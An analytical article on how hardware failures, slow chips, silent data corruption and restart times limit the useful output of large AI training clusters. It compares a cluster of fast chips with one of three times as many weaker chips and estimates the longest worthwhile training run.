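The formula assumes that failures are independent and that r stays constant. On RSC-1, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days over the year. A GPU driver bug was the main cause in late 2023, until a patch fixed it. In the summer of 2024, network links on a handful of servers caused another spike. The recorded rate also tends to rise when Meta adds a health check, because the check reveals faults that had gone unnoticed.

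Some servers fail repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues call these lemon nodes and found 24 on RSC-1, or 1.2 per cent of its servers. A job on 64 randomly chosen servers would include at least one lemon node 54 per cent of the time, and a job on 500 servers would almost always include one. Detecting and removing them lowered the failure rate of jobs with 512 or more GPUs from 14 to 4 per cent.

Problems were concentrated in a few machines on other clusters too. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4 of the 848 A40 and A100 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, produced all of the roughly 39,000 memory errors that the hardware failed to contain. A single GPU produced 99 per cent of them.

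This concentration lets an operator with many weak chips lower r considerably by discarding a few servers. Finding those servers before they fail is harder. Lablup examined 751 measurements from its servers around the time of ten GPU failures, and no single measurement stood out across the different types of failure. One GPU had automatically repaired 254 faulty memory rows, at an accelerating pace but without any error message, before its server stopped detecting it.

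Servers also share power, storage and networks. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none caused by GPU errors. Three came from networks, two from the file system and two from maintenance, and the other followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Such an outage interrupts a job once, however many chips it affects, so the number of these interruptions need not grow in proportion to N.

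Other shared faults appear only when a cluster is large. Lablup's cluster passed tests on two to four servers, but when 60 servers started a job together, their many small reads overwhelmed the storage system, and loading took more than eight hours. After engineers divided the files differently and adjusted the storage, loading took less than eight minutes.

### Chips, memory, cables or FLOP/s

Cluster B would fail three times as often as cluster A if failures scaled with the number of chips, but equally often if they scaled with total FLOP/s. The measured rates are closer to scaling with the number of chips. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100, but the H100s that trained Llama 3 failed only 1.6 times as often per chip as RSC-2's A100s, and less often than RSC-1's. Lablup's B200s are more than twice as fast as H100s, but their failure rate per chip is between those of the two A100 clusters.

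How a cluster is operated and what jobs it runs can affect its failure rate almost as much as a threefold difference in the number of chips. RSC-1 and RSC-2 have the same design and chips, but RSC-1's failure rate is 2.8 times as high. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that RSC-1's jobs strain its GPUs more, since Meta replaces them about three times as often as RSC-2's. At the failure rate of Meta's later job, Cluster B would fail about as often as Cluster A would at RSC-1's rate.

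The causes of failure listed for the later job allow a rougher but more detailed estimate. The table groups them by the quantity each probably grows with.

| What failed | Share of interruptions | Probably grows with |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 23% | Amount of memory |
| GPU chip, including numerical errors | 14% | Number or area of chips |
| Other server parts, operating system, maintenance | 41% | Number of servers |
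| Network and communication timeouts | 14% | Number of links and switches |
| Software bugs and unknown causes | 8% | Little or nothing in the hardware |

Suppose each of B's chips has a third of the memory and silicon of one of A's, so that both clusters have the same total amount. If B still has eight chips per server, only server and network failures triple. B would fail 2.1 times as often as A, or every 24 minutes when A fails every 50. With 24 chips per server, B would have no more servers than A and would fail 1.3 times as often, or every 39 minutes. This assumes that larger servers are as reliable as smaller ones. The grouping of failures is also imprecise, since some of the PCIe faults were in GPUs.

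Memory errors seem to grow with the amount of memory. Cui, Patke and colleagues' *Story of Two GPUs*, a later version of the Delta study, found that H100s had memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, but only 1.3 times as often per gigabyte. The researchers suspect that the H100's larger memory explains most of the increase. This may also be why memory was the most common cause of failure in Meta's later job, although the earlier version of the study found the A100 generation's memory to be over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. That comparison left out 39,000 errors from a few defective GPUs, and it counted errors rather than interrupted jobs. Many errors do not stop a job. On Delta, jobs survived about a third of the errors on the links between GPUs.

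Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 3.6 times the memory of Nvidia's NVL72 but only 1.7 times the FLOP/s, so it does not fit the favourable case, in which weaker chips have proportionally less memory. If its memory is as reliable per gigabyte as Nvidia's, a cluster of these systems would have about twice as many memory failures as an Nvidia cluster with the same total speed.

A larger cluster of weaker chips also has many more optical links. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their first switch fail each month. With one such link per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 57 of these failures a month. If the cluster were interrupted at the same rate as Meta's later job, they would account for about 7 per cent of all interruptions, which is close to the 5 per cent that Meta attributes to switches and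 cables.

The CloudMatrix has 18 transceivers per chip, or nine links. If Cluster B were built this way and its links failed at Alibaba's rate, it would lose one about every 28 minutes. If every lost link stopped the run, this alone would shorten B's MTTF from 17 to about 11 minutes. In practice, the network can often send data around a broken link. Kokolis and colleagues introduced errors into the links among 512 GPUs and found that adaptive routing, which avoids bad or congested links, kept bandwidth much higher. When RSC-1 was new and lacked such protection, it lost 50 to 75 per cent of its bandwidth.

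*Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) gives availability instead of failure rates for Google's TPUs. An Ironwood pod consists of 144 cubes of 64 chips, and at least 130 cubes are fully working for 95 per cent of the month. A cube counts as unhealthy if even one chip or link fails. If cubes fail independently, as Google's model assumes, each is out of service about 6.5 per cent of the time. This would mean one failure per 22,000 chip-hours if repairs take one day, or one per 66,000 if they take three. TPUs may therefore be about as reliable as GPUs, but availability alone is not enough to confirm this.

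None of these studies gives failure rates for GB200 racks or Huawei's Ascend chips. Lablup's B200s are in ordinary servers, without the copper backplane that caused trouble in the early racks. Kokolis and colleagues expect the rack to replace the server as the unit of repair in GB200 systems, so operators may have to take more chips out of service for a single fault. The missing data matter more for Ascend, because estimates for a large Chinese cluster have to use r from Nvidia hardware. If the real rate were twice as high, the MTTF would be half as long.

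### Slow chips

A slow chip can waste more computing time than a broken one, because it may not trigger an error while all the others wait for it at every step. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) uses records of training jobs to simulate how fast the jobs would have run without slow workers. Slow workers delayed 42.5 per cent of the jobs and wasted 10.4 per cent of all GPU-hours. More than a tenth of the jobs wasted at least 21.3 per cent of their GPU-hours, and about 1 per cent wasted at least 45 per cent.

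Defective hardware causes only part of this loss. According to Lablup, the study attributes the loss mainly to workloads, for example to pipeline stages of unequal length or pauses while a program clears its memory. But the worst cases probably come from faulty or misconfigured servers. All the jobs that ran at less than a third of their proper speed were large, and fewer than 3 per cent of their workers caused the slowdown, usually because they computed slowly. Lablup also cites research by Wu and colleagues on clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, where slow components affected 59 per cent of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs. These jobs took about 35 per cent longer on average.

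Adding chips only slightly increases the delay caused by ordinary variation in chip speed. If the chips' step times follow a bell curve, the slowest of 100,000 is typically about 4.4 standard deviations slower than average, and the slowest of 300,000 about 4.6. Defects are a greater problem. If one chip in 100,000 is badly slowed at any given moment, Cluster A contains at least one such chip 63 per cent of the time and Cluster B 95 per cent of the time. B's operators would have to find slow chips almost continuously.

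Software can quickly find the GPU that is delaying the others. A tool built by Salpekar and colleagues compares how long each GPU spends in an exchange of data. The GPU causing the delay usually spends the least time there, because it arrives last, when the others are already waiting. Analysing 32,000 GPUs this way takes less than five seconds. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures on jobs with hundreds of GPUs, the tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. These failures stopped the jobs completely, however, so the tests are weaker evidence of how well the tool finds chips that are merely slow.

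*Guard* (2026) detects slow servers by monitoring hardware and network signals during training on thousands of GPUs and by testing servers offline. The offline tests reveal some faults that the usual communication and stress tests miss. In production, *Guard* reduced the variation in speed between runs from 20 to 1 per cent and made training steps up to 70 per cent more efficient. Lablup's operators had no measurements of speed at each step, so they noticed slow servers only when they compared whole training sessions.

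### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip can produce a wrong result without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. The corruption can spread to the entire cluster because a wrong gradient enters the average that every replica applies. With more replicas, each has less weight in the average, so a small error does less harm, but a very large one can still ruin the update.

In Meta's later job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and individual investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server holding those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

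Meta now also looks for such servers by running the same training several times on a single server. The order of operations normally varies slightly between runs, which slightly changes the results, so Meta switches off the software features that cause this variation. If the saved models still differ, the server is faulty. Each server can run this test on its own, so a larger cluster need not take longer to check, but a server can't contribute to the main training job while it is being tested. If faulty servers are as common elsewhere as in Meta's job, Cluster A would contain about 20 and Cluster B about 60.

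Real defects are hard to reproduce. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that the corruption seen in large training runs usually comes from hidden flaws that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear. A server can therefore pass a short test and still corrupt a later run. Kokolis and colleagues write that users of Meta's research clusters rarely complained about silent corruption. However, small jobs are less likely to include a defective server, and their users may not notice a small error.

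In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that faults can turn values into "not a number", cause brief jumps in the loss or push the parameters permanently off course. They proposed repeating the latest training step whenever a check detects a suspicious parameter update, which limited the harm in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On a permanently defective chip, though, the repeated step could go wrong in the same way, so operators would still have to find and remove the affected server.

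A check that watches for large jumps can also miss the more harmful errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that a large initial deviation may disappear as training continues, while a smaller one can bias later updates and do permanent damage. Its proposed protection brought training results close to those of a fault-free run. Other defences repeat calculations and compare the results, but checking an entire run this way would take about twice the computing power. Meta's 37 interruptions include only the corruption that somebody noticed, so the true number of such errors is probably higher.

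## How much training time failures cost

A cluster can fail every half hour and still lose little training time if it recovers within seconds. To compare clusters A and B, we need both the number of failures and the time lost per failure.

A run loses time in three ways. It pauses, at least briefly, to save each checkpoint. After a failure, it has to restart, which means replacing the broken server, reconnecting the chips and loading the latest checkpoint while the healthy chips wait. It then repeats the work it had done after saving that checkpoint.

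### How often to save

Suppose saving a checkpoint costs c hours of training and the run saves one every t hours. Saving then takes up a share c ÷ t of the time. N chips that each fail r times per hour cause N × r failures per hour. A failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so each one destroys t ÷ 2 hours of work. Together, these losses are

loss from saving and repeating = c ÷ t + N × r × t ÷ 2

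Saving more often costs more time for checkpoints but leaves less work to repeat. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c ÷ t² + N × r ÷ 2, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

t = √(2c ÷ (N × r))

At this interval, the run spends as much time saving as repeating lost work, and the two together take up a fraction √(2c × N × r) of the time. This fraction grows with the square root of the number of chips, so it doubles when a cluster has four times as many chips. The time lost to restarts grows faster, in direct proportion to the number of chips. If each restart takes u hours, restarts take up a fraction N × r × u of the time, and saving more often does not reduce it.

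If Cluster A fails every 50 minutes and saving a checkpoint takes 2.5 seconds, it loses 4 per cent of its time to saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. Cluster B, which fails three times as often, loses 7 per cent. If restarting after each failure takes ten minutes, restarts take up 20 per cent of A's time and 60 per cent of B's.

Kokolis and colleagues at Meta combine the three losses in one formula. If a run needs W hours in total to make R hours of lasting progress, it has N × r × W failures, each of which costs u + t ÷ 2 hours, and it spends R × c ÷ t hours saving. Therefore

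W = R + N × r × W × (u + t ÷ 2) + R × c ÷ t

and the effective training time, E = R ÷ W, is

E = [1 − N × r × (u + t ÷ 2)] ÷ (1 + c ÷ t)

Their full formula also includes the time a job waits in a queue, which matters on a shared research cluster. For large jobs on about 8,000 GPUs, the formula came within about 5 per cent of simulated results. It holds only if restarting and repeating lost work take much less time than the cluster usually runs between failures.

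For 12,000 GPUs at the failure rate of RSC-1, the less reliable of Meta's two research clusters, the formula gives an effective training time of 74 per cent if saving and restarting take five minutes each. This rises to 92 per cent if saving takes ten seconds. Kokolis and colleagues conclude that a job of this size can reach 90 per cent only if saving is that fast or the failure rate falls to less than a sixth of RSC-1's.

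### The case that failures will not limit scaling

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (2024) applies this square-root rule to Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. Each checkpoint stores three 4-byte numbers per parameter, or 4.9 terabytes. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, so saving took about 2.4 seconds. With 16,384 GPUs and a failure every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about four minutes, and saving checkpoints and repeating lost work take up 2.1 per cent of the time.

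Epoch AI then asks how large a cluster could become before failures came as fast as it could save checkpoints. With one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and 2.5 seconds per checkpoint, that happens at about 70 million GPUs. The limit rises to about 560 million if the GPUs keep their checkpoints in one another's memory, because each GPU would need only 0.32 seconds to send its 4-gigabyte share to four others over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link.

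A developer with that many GPUs would train a larger model. Training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the checkpoint grows only in proportion to it, so each GPU would have less to save. Epoch AI estimates the limit for such models at 94 billion GPUs or more.

All the GPUs holding copies of the same data could fail at once, but this is unlikely. Epoch AI calculates that 1,000 GPUs with two copies of everything would lose data this way once in 533 runs of 60 days, though its formula gives about once in 32,000 runs.

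Keeping copies in memory can slow training considerably. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared recovery methods on eight older V100 GPUs, where in-memory copies slowed training by 3.7 to 176 per cent, depending on how the GPUs divided the work. Aljbab and Barrak warn that these percentages do not carry over to frontier clusters, and production systems do much better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies its checkpoints to other servers after every training step, at moments when the network is idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this slowed training by less than 0.9 per cent. A run that saves at every step also has very little work to repeat after a failure, so Epoch AI is probably right that saving checkpoints and repeating lost work will not limit large clusters.

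However, Epoch AI's formula has no term for restarts. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 needed about five minutes to recover from a failure, because each of its 128 replicas had to load its own copy of the checkpoint from storage. Five minutes every three hours adds 2.8 per cent of training time to the loss, which more than doubles it. With one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and ten-minute restarts, the limit on cluster size falls from 70 million GPUs to 300,000, the size of Cluster B, because a cluster that large fails every ten minutes on average and has no time left to train.

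Epoch AI expects recovery to be faster when a spare server that is already running can load its data from another GPU's memory. That would shorten the loading, but loading is only part of a restart, according to Meta's measurements.

### Ten minutes in every eighteen

On about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues at Meta found ordinary restarts acceptable. Their job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on effective training. It stopped about every two and a half hours, so each interruption must have cost five to eight minutes in total. On 98,000 GPUs, a restart alone took up to ten minutes, even after the engineers had worked hard to shorten it. The time goes to several tasks:

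- **Finding a replacement server.** This takes up to five minutes if the job returns all its GPUs and asks for new ones. Keeping a few spare servers ready removes most of the delay.
- **Reconnecting the GPUs.** This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, or 12 times as long for six times as many GPUs.
- **Starting the software, checking the hardware and loading the checkpoint.** The time for these tasks hardly grew with the size of the cluster.
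- **Running the first step.** It can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and prepare the training data.

These timings are noisy because Meta could not afford to repeat such large tests, but they suggest that restarts become slower as clusters grow. If so, the loss from restarts grows faster than the number of chips.

Salpekar and colleagues assume one failure every 18 minutes at this size, the higher of the two rates in the previous section. If each failure takes up ten minutes, eight of every 18 minutes remain for training, an effective training time of 44 per cent.

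This calculation assumes that failures continue at the same rate during restarts and that each adds a full ten minutes of lost time. Kokolis and colleagues' formula makes the same assumptions, so it also gives 44 per cent if saving and repeating work take no time, although restarts this frequent are well outside the range in which the formula holds. If chips never failed during a restart, the cluster would train for 18 minutes after each one, and its effective training time would be 18 ÷ 28, or 64 per cent. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula based on this assumption.

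The true figure probably lies in between. Chips can fail during a restart, but such a failure only forces the restart to begin again, so it usually costs less than ten additional minutes. Epoch AI derives the average time needed to complete a task when randomly timed failures keep sending it back to the start. Applied to a restart, it is

time to complete a restart = MTTF × [exp(u ÷ MTTF) − 1]

The cluster then trains for one MTTF on average before the next failure, so

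E = MTTF ÷ (MTTF + time to complete a restart) = exp(−u ÷ MTTF)

For a ten-minute restart and an MTTF of 18 minutes, this gives 57 per cent. All three figures leave out the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work, so an actual run would do somewhat worse.

### Restarting only the broken replica

When one replica breaks down, the others still have the full model and could continue. Ordinary training software stops them anyway, because it cannot change the membership of a group of GPUs that exchange gradients. Meta wrote its own software for this exchange. In its test, 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each trained a model with several trillion parameters in four buildings. The system handles a failure as follows:

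1. If a replica does not respond within 60 seconds, the others drop it from the exchange.
2. Each remaining replica checks whether all its GPUs have received the complete set of gradients. If they have, it updates its parameters. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. The remaining 11 replicas continue, with a batch that is a twelfth smaller.
4. Meanwhile, a spare server takes the place of the broken one, and the failed replica restarts its 8,192 GPUs.
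5. When it is ready, the replica copies the current state of the model from servers in the healthy replicas while these calculate the next step.
6. The returning replica has calculated nothing in that step, so it contributes a gradient of zeros. It still receives the sum of the other gradients and applies the same update, which makes its parameters identical to theirs. It trains normally from the next step on.

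A training replica that has been offline needs only the current parameters to rejoin the run. It then resumes its own share of the training text where it left off, so the run neither skips nor repeats any data. In many other replicated systems, a returning machine has to redo everything it missed, and the others slow down until it catches up.

Salpekar and colleagues report that this reduces the stall, the time during which all replicas stand still, from ten minutes to three. The failed replica still needs ten minutes to recover, but for seven of them the other 11 keep training. Effective training time therefore rises to

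(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80 per cent

The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68 per cent, but only 11/12 matches its stated result.

The three-minute stall is also slightly shorter than what Meta measured. In the test, the replicas stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the failed replica returned, or 4.7 minutes in total. A software bug and a mechanism that prevents sudden changes in power consumption caused about 90 seconds of this. Meta had found remedies for both but had not yet rerun the test. With a stall of 4.7 minutes, effective training time would be 72 per cent.

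Losing and regaining replicas changes the amount of text in each batch, but this did no significant harm in Meta's small-scale test on 256 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens and tested them on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. In the harshest case they show, three replicas were missing twice in every 11,000 steps, for 4,000 steps each time. Making smaller updates while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations in the loss.

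The small models in this test trained with some replicas missing for 73 per cent of the steps, a larger share than would be missing replicas in a full-scale run. But replicas rarely left or returned during the test. On 100,000 GPUs, with 20-second steps and a failure every 18 minutes, a replica would drop out about every 54 steps, or 8,000 times in 100 days. Meta's full-scale test was too short to show whether this would harm a frontier model over a whole run, though the small-scale results suggest serious harm is unlikely.

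### Spare servers and faster restarts

The Chinese company ByteDance restarts the whole job after a failure but tries to do it quickly. Wan and colleagues report that effective training took up to 97 per cent of the time in a three-month run, which trained a model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs.

Much of the time ByteDance's system saves comes from detecting faults early. It detects a missing GPU within ten seconds, whereas standard training software may wait about ten minutes for a reply before timing out. When a job hangs without an error message, the system compares what the programs on all servers are doing and looks for those that differ. It then removes the whole group of servers that contains the suspected faulty ones, for example eight servers when only one or two are faulty. Engineers can look for the exact cause later, while training continues.

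Spare servers that have already tested themselves and loaded their software take over from failed ones at once. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover the failures expected on 99 per cent of days, which means four for a job on 1,024 servers. Epoch AI expects 20 servers to fail every hour in a cluster with a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, so 480 spares would be enough even if each replacement took a day. In both cases the spares make up about 0.4 per cent of the servers. Cluster B would need three times as many spares as Cluster A, but the same share of its servers.

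Wan and colleagues also measured how restart times grow with the cluster. Ending a job and scheduling it again from scratch took 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384. Keeping the software environment in place cut these times to 46 and 65 seconds. That trend is promising for large clusters, but extrapolating it would be risky, because Meta's time for reconnecting GPUs was also short at about 16,000 GPUs and became a problem only on larger clusters.

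The 97 per cent also depends on the modest size of the cluster. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents for this run, roughly one every 12 hours, including planned code changes. If the run lost 3 per cent of three months, it lost an average of 22 minutes per incident. A few difficult faults that took very long to find probably raised that average. With the same incident rate per GPU and the same average loss per incident, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have an incident every 71 minutes and lose about 30 per cent of its time.

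### Simulations of larger clusters

Only simulations exist for clusters of 600,000 GPUs. Lee and colleagues expect such a cluster to fail every five minutes. They assume that restart time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, so they expect a full restart to take more than an hour. If no failures occurred during restarts, the cluster would spend 8 per cent of its time training. If any failure forced the restart to begin again, completing one restart would take about a year and a half on average.

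A cluster of this size therefore has to keep running through most failures. A simple way to do this is to give each share of the batch to several replicas, so that if one fails, another has the result. But using three replicas for each share triples the computing power the run needs.

Lee and colleagues' method, SPARe, does less redundant work. Each replica receives an ordered list of several shares, and every share appears on several lists. Until a replica fails, each one calculates only the first share on its list. When one does fail, the system reorders the lists so that the others can cover the missing share with as little extra work as possible. In the simulations, training took 40 to 50 per cent less time than with simple copying.

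Even so, SPARe needs two to three times as much computation as a run without failures, so at least half of the cluster's work is redundant. This is because SPARe calculates every share of the batch in every step, while Meta's system continues with a smaller batch after a failure. If stalls stayed at three minutes, Meta's method would leave about half of the time for training even with a failure every five minutes. SPARe's extra computation therefore gains little unless smaller batches harm the model.

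The simulations also overestimate how fast a cluster can react. Lee and colleagues assume that dropping a failed replica takes almost no time, because earlier research measured tens of milliseconds for hundreds of servers. At Meta, it took one minute just to recognise the failure.

### Clusters A and B

The table shows effective training time for both clusters at the two failure rates from the previous section, assuming B's chips are as reliable as A's. The "Meta's count" figures subtract the full stall for every failure, while the "random failures" figures use the exponential formula. The columns for three-minute stalls also subtract the work lost over the next seven minutes, while one of 12 replicas is missing.

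| Cluster and MTTF | 10-minute restart, Meta's count | 10-minute restart, random failures | 3-minute stall, Meta's count | 3-minute stall, random failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50 minutes | 80% | 82% | 93% | 93% |
| B, 16.7 minutes | 40% | 55% | 79% | 80% |
| A, 18 minutes | 44% | 57% | 80% | 81% |
| B, 6 minutes | 0% | 19% | 40% | 51% |

With ten-minute restarts and the higher failure rate, B would do only a third as much useful work as A. By Meta's count it would make no progress, because on average it fails again before it can finish restarting. But failures are irregular, so some restarts would succeed and B would train for a while before the next failure.

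Fault tolerance helps B more than A. At the lower failure rate, it raises B's useful output from between half and two thirds of A's to about 85 per cent of A's. At the higher rate, B reaches only 50 to 63 per cent. Shortening the stall further would also help B more. At the higher rate, each minute cut from the stall adds about 15 percentage points to B's effective training time, as Meta measures it, but only 5 to A's. Faster detection alone could save most of a minute.

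The comparison assumes the same restart time for both clusters, which favours B. If reconnection time grows in proportion to the number of chips, B needs 600 seconds to reconnect instead of 200, and a full restart takes almost 17 minutes. At the lower failure rate, B's effective training time would then fall from 55 to 37 per cent. Fault tolerance avoids much of this problem, because B's owner can keep each replica at about 8,000 chips and run 36 replicas instead of 12, provided the cluster has enough memory for that many copies of the model.

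On the other hand, the table may exaggerate how often B fails. If larger servers hold 24 weak chips each, as in the previous section's more favourable estimate, B fails every 39 minutes when A fails every 50. With three-minute stalls, B's effective training time would be 91 per cent, almost the same as A's.

### When more chips reduce the output

If B's owner tries to make up for lost time by adding chips, the cluster fails more often. Its useful output is proportional to N × E, or N × exp(−N × r × u). Output peaks at N = 1 ÷ (r × u), where the MTTF equals the length of the stall. Beyond that size, each additional chip reduces output because the added failures waste more work than the chip contributes.

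The next table gives useful output as the number of A's chips that could do the same work without interruption. The figures come from the exponential formula and exclude the small loss from missing replicas.

| A's MTTF and length of stall | Output of A | Output of B | Best number of weak chips | Output at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes, 10-minute stall | 82,000 | 55,000 | 500,000 | 61,000 |
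| 50 minutes, 3-minute stall | 94,000 | 84,000 | 1,670,000 | 204,000 |
| 18 minutes, 10-minute stall | 57,000 | 19,000 | 180,000 | 22,000 |
| 18 minutes, 3-minute stall | 85,000 | 61,000 | 600,000 | 74,000 |

With ten-minute restarts and the higher failure rate, B is already so large that switching off 120,000 of its 300,000 chips would increase its useful work by 17 per cent. ChinaTalk also predicts a point at which more chips no longer help, but attributes it to network traffic rather than failures.

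The number of chips that maximizes output depends on how often each chip fails and how long each failure stops the cluster, but not on how fast the chips are. A developer whose chips are a third as fast therefore has a third of the maximum output. In three of the four cases, no number of weak chips can match A. In the fourth, with the lower failure rate and three-minute stalls, B could match A with about 350,000 chips, only a sixth more than it has.

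## Whether a longer run can make up for a slower cluster

Failures and slow networks reduce the useful work a cluster does per day, but the owner of Cluster B could make up for this by training for longer than the owner of Cluster A. A cluster with half the useful speed of another does the same arithmetic in twice the time. Long runs are riskier, though, and while they last, other developers start new runs with better chips and methods.

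### Routine failures and rare ones

A run that lasts twice as long has twice as many failures but loses the same share of its time to them. If B loses a fifth of its first month to stalls and restarts, it should lose about a fifth of its tenth month too.

The longer a run lasts, the greater the chance of a rare event that ruins all of it, such as a hidden software error or corruption in every saved checkpoint. Suppose such events occur at random, once in 1,000 days on average. A 100-day run then has a 10 per cent chance of being ruined, and a 300-day run a 26 per cent chance. If each event sends the run back to the start, the formula for interrupted restarts gives an average time to finish of 105 days for the shorter run and 350 for the longer one.

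The real rate of these rare events is unknown, and a developer who keeps old checkpoints usually has to go back only to the last good one. Rare events therefore make a long run riskier but don't rule it out.

### The longest useful run

Progress in chips and methods outside the run sets a tighter limit on its length. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who must finish a model by a fixed date and decide when to start. Starting later leaves less time for training but lets the developer use better chips and methods. Effective compute accounts for both effects by multiplying the number of operations performed in training by the efficiency gained from better methods.

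Suppose the effective compute per day available to a new run grows at rate g, and each run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A run that starts at time s and finishes at time F then achieves

effective compute = constant × exp(g × s) × (F − s)

The derivative with respect to s is proportional to exp(g × s) × [g × (F − s) − 1]. It is positive, so waiting helps, as long as more than 1 ÷ g remains before the deadline. After that, waiting hurts. The best duration is therefore

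F − s = 1 ÷ g

If effective compute triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, and the best run lasts 0.91 years, about 11 months.

Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years when they counted only improvements in computing speed per dollar, and 1.2 years when they also counted better algorithms. Epoch AI has since updated the inputs to threefold algorithmic progress and 1.35-fold hardware progress a year, which gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

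Algorithmic progress is the least certain part of any such figure, because estimates of it differ enormously. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6-fold a year for a fixed model size and amount of data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has a best guess of tenfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold for models that match what others have already achieved. The table combines each estimate with hardware progress of 1.35-fold.

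| Algorithmic progress per year | g | Best duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.77 | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| 6-fold | 2.09 | 5.7 months |
| 10-fold | 2.60 | 4.6 months |
| 60-fold | 4.39 | 2.7 months |

By the same formula, a run twice as long as the best duration still achieves 74 per cent of the maximum, and one three times as long achieves 41 per cent.

The formula also shows how slow a cluster can be before a longer run can't make up for it. Suppose both clusters already exist, so only algorithms improve, at threefold a year, and A trains for 100 days. A cluster with half of A's useful speed must start 100 days earlier to do the same arithmetic by the same date. It then uses older methods and gets only 74 per cent of A's effective compute. Starting earlier still and training for 11 months, the best duration, raises this only to 83 per cent, so no run length lets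 it match A.

To match A's 100-day run by the same date, a cluster needs at least 61 per cent of A's useful speed. With slower links, 16 chips per layer, three-minute stalls and the lower failure rate, B has about 67 per cent and could match that run in about 205 days. If algorithms weren't improving, 150 days would be enough. At the higher failure rate, B has at most half of A's useful speed and can't catch up. If A already trains for the best duration, any slower cluster falls short in proportion to how much slower it is.

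### Without access to better chips

Export controls that keep a developer from buying better chips reduce g, which lengthens the best run. That sounds like an advantage for a slow cluster, but the developer still finishes later. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked this out in 1999 for astronomers wondering whether to buy a computer now or go to the beach for two years first. They fixed the amount of work instead of the finishing date. If a job would take N years on the machines available today, the earliest it can be finished is after

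(1 ÷ g) × [1 + ln(g × N)]

years, of which the last 1 ÷ g are spent computing. The formula applies when N is longer than 1 ÷ g. A smaller job should start at once.

Take a training run that would need three years with today's chips and methods:

| What improves | Best duration | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3-fold a year, chips 1.35-fold | 8.6 months | After 21 months |
| Algorithms 3-fold, chips not at all | 10.9 months | After 24 months |
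| Algorithms 2-fold, chips not at all | 17.3 months | After 30 months |

Halving the cluster's speed doubles N, which delays the finish by ln 2 ÷ g, the time that progress takes to double effective compute. In the second row, that delay is 7.6 months.

Weak hardware may also slow a developer's algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some new methods help large runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. If so, a developer whose runs stop growing would miss some of the gain even from widely known methods. But the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments no larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data, and those gains might depend less on the size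 of the run.

### How long runs actually last

Most known runs are much shorter than these limits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days, according to Epoch AI, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. But Epoch AI estimates, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach the limit of about nine months around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. On this trend, frontier runs in late 2026 would last about seven months, and a developer with half the useful speed would need about 14 months to do the same arithmetic.

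Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI finds that training time grew 1.53-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Once runs stop getting longer, developers have to add chips faster to sustain the same growth, which puts those using weak chips at a disadvantage.

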